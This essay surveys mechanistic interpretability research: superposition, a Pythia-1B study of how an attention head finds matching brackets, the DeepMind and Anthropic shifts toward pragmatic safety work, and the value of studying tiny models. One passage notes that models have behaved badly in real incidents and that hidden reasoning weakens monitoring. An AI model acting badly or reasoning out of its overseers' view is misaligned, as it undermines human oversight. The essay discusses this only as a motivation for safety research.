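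The model that counts distinct symbols has 22 tokens and a residual stream of 32 numbers, so the tokens' directions don't need to overlap. A language model may need to represent far more features than its vectors have dimensions. If so, the features' directions overlap, as they did in Behrens and colleagues' models with small embeddings. This is called superposition, and it means that a table entry that looks like a connection may be partly interference.

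How much superposition large models contain is in dispute. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for it. In a preliminary check of a language model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of neurons had one main function when positive and negative activity were counted separately. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work solid but in some ways overstated, and notes that the 90% is not directly comparable to an earlier figure of 1.7%. If Cammarata is right, large models are easier to interpret than many researchers feared. That would help researchers understand the feed-forward layers, which attention-only transformers don't have, but it would not show that the two kinds of model use the same algorithms.

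### Separating content from position in a billion-parameter model

Despite these differences, some controls from small models also work in larger ones. Ji and colleagues examined a head in layer 14 of Pythia-1B (counting from 0) that helps find the opening bracket that the next closing bracket must match. They wanted to know whether the head finds this bracket by content or by position.

The model encodes position with RoPE, but it rotates only 64 of the 256 dimensions in the head's queries and keys. Leaving out a constant factor, the attention score is therefore a sum of two parts:

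$$s_{ij} = q_i^{\text{unrot}} \cdot k_j^{\text{unrot}} \;+\; q_i^{\text{rot}} \cdot R_{i-j}\, k_j^{\text{rot}},$$

where $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. Ji and colleagues recomputed the attention pattern with each part alone. They then checked how often the position with the most attention was the matching opening bracket, giving equal weight to different distances:

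| Part of the score | Most attention on the matching bracket |
|---|---|
| Both parts | 17.57% |
| Unrotated part alone | 15.27% |
| Rotated part alone | 0.041% |

The unrotated part alone preserves most of the head's success. The rotated part alone does worse than choosing at random among the 80 positions in the window, which would be right more than 1% of the time, so it must consistently favour wrong positions.

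This separates content from position only imperfectly, because the rotated part also depends on the tokens, and the unrotated part can use any information about position that earlier layers have written into the residual stream. To address this, Ji and colleagues ran a second test in which they replaced the key at the matching bracket with the key from the same position in another string, where the opening bracket was of a different type. Average attention to that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the head relies heavily on content.

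Even with both parts of the score, the head attended most to the matching bracket in fewer than one case in five, so "this head attends to the matching bracket" would be a poor description of what it does on a typical input. The head still matters, since removing the answer directions from its output lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points.

The study also shows why it is important to check an untrained model. Before any training, a linear probe on Pythia-1B's second layer explained 86% of the variance in nesting depth. For the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, the variance explained rose from 3% before training to 68% afterwards, so only this second result is evidence of something the model learned.

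The account as a whole is less complete than one would expect for a tiny model. When Ji and colleagues removed everything from the outputs of 24 components except the information they could name, the correct bracket kept 76% of its lead over an incorrect one. They studied one model and mainly one artificial task.

### Whether work on tiny models is worth doing

Induction and name completion leave room for disagreement about how much researchers can learn from tiny models. Critics point to a poor record at scale. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models in 2024 and 2025. Those methods mostly broke a model's activity down into features rather than testing a stated algorithm, so their failure is a reason for caution about scaling up in general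 but not direct evidence about the tests described here.

Two leading laboratories have moved away from the goal that first motivated much of this work. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking it into parts, but now gives priority to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

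Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models can solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Models have also behaved badly in real incidents, and someone has to find out why. These reasons would apply even if every published account of a tiny transformer were correct. But they weaken the argument that studying tiny models is a first step towards complete explanations of large ones. If the laboratories with the most access to large models no longer make such explanations their main goal, researchers need another reason to study small ones.

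Defenders of research on tiny models can offer two reasons for it. Tiny models can suggest mechanisms to look for in larger ones, as they did with induction heads. They also let researchers check which tests work, because the right answer is known in some cases. For example, zero ablation often ranked the wrong circuit above the right one in models with known mechanisms, which is useful to know before relying on it in a model that nobody understands. Barez and colleagues list the ambitious and pragmatic approaches among six orientations within the field, each with its own aims and trade-offs. A pragmatic researcher who monitors a large model still needs tests that work.

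I think the second reason is the stronger one.

Testing a method on a tiny model can be informative even if the model doesn't resemble a large one, because a test that gives wrong answers in a simple case deserves little trust in a complicated one. But a test that works on a model with two heads may still fail on a model where eight heads perform a task together.

To test whether a claim about a small model holds in larger ones, a researcher can add the features the small model lacks one at a time. For induction, these could be feed-forward layers, then a second task, then a vocabulary larger than the embedding dimension, and finally natural text. The researcher would repeat the same patches on several seeds after each addition. If the patches stop giving the predicted answers, the most recent addition is the first place to look for the reason.
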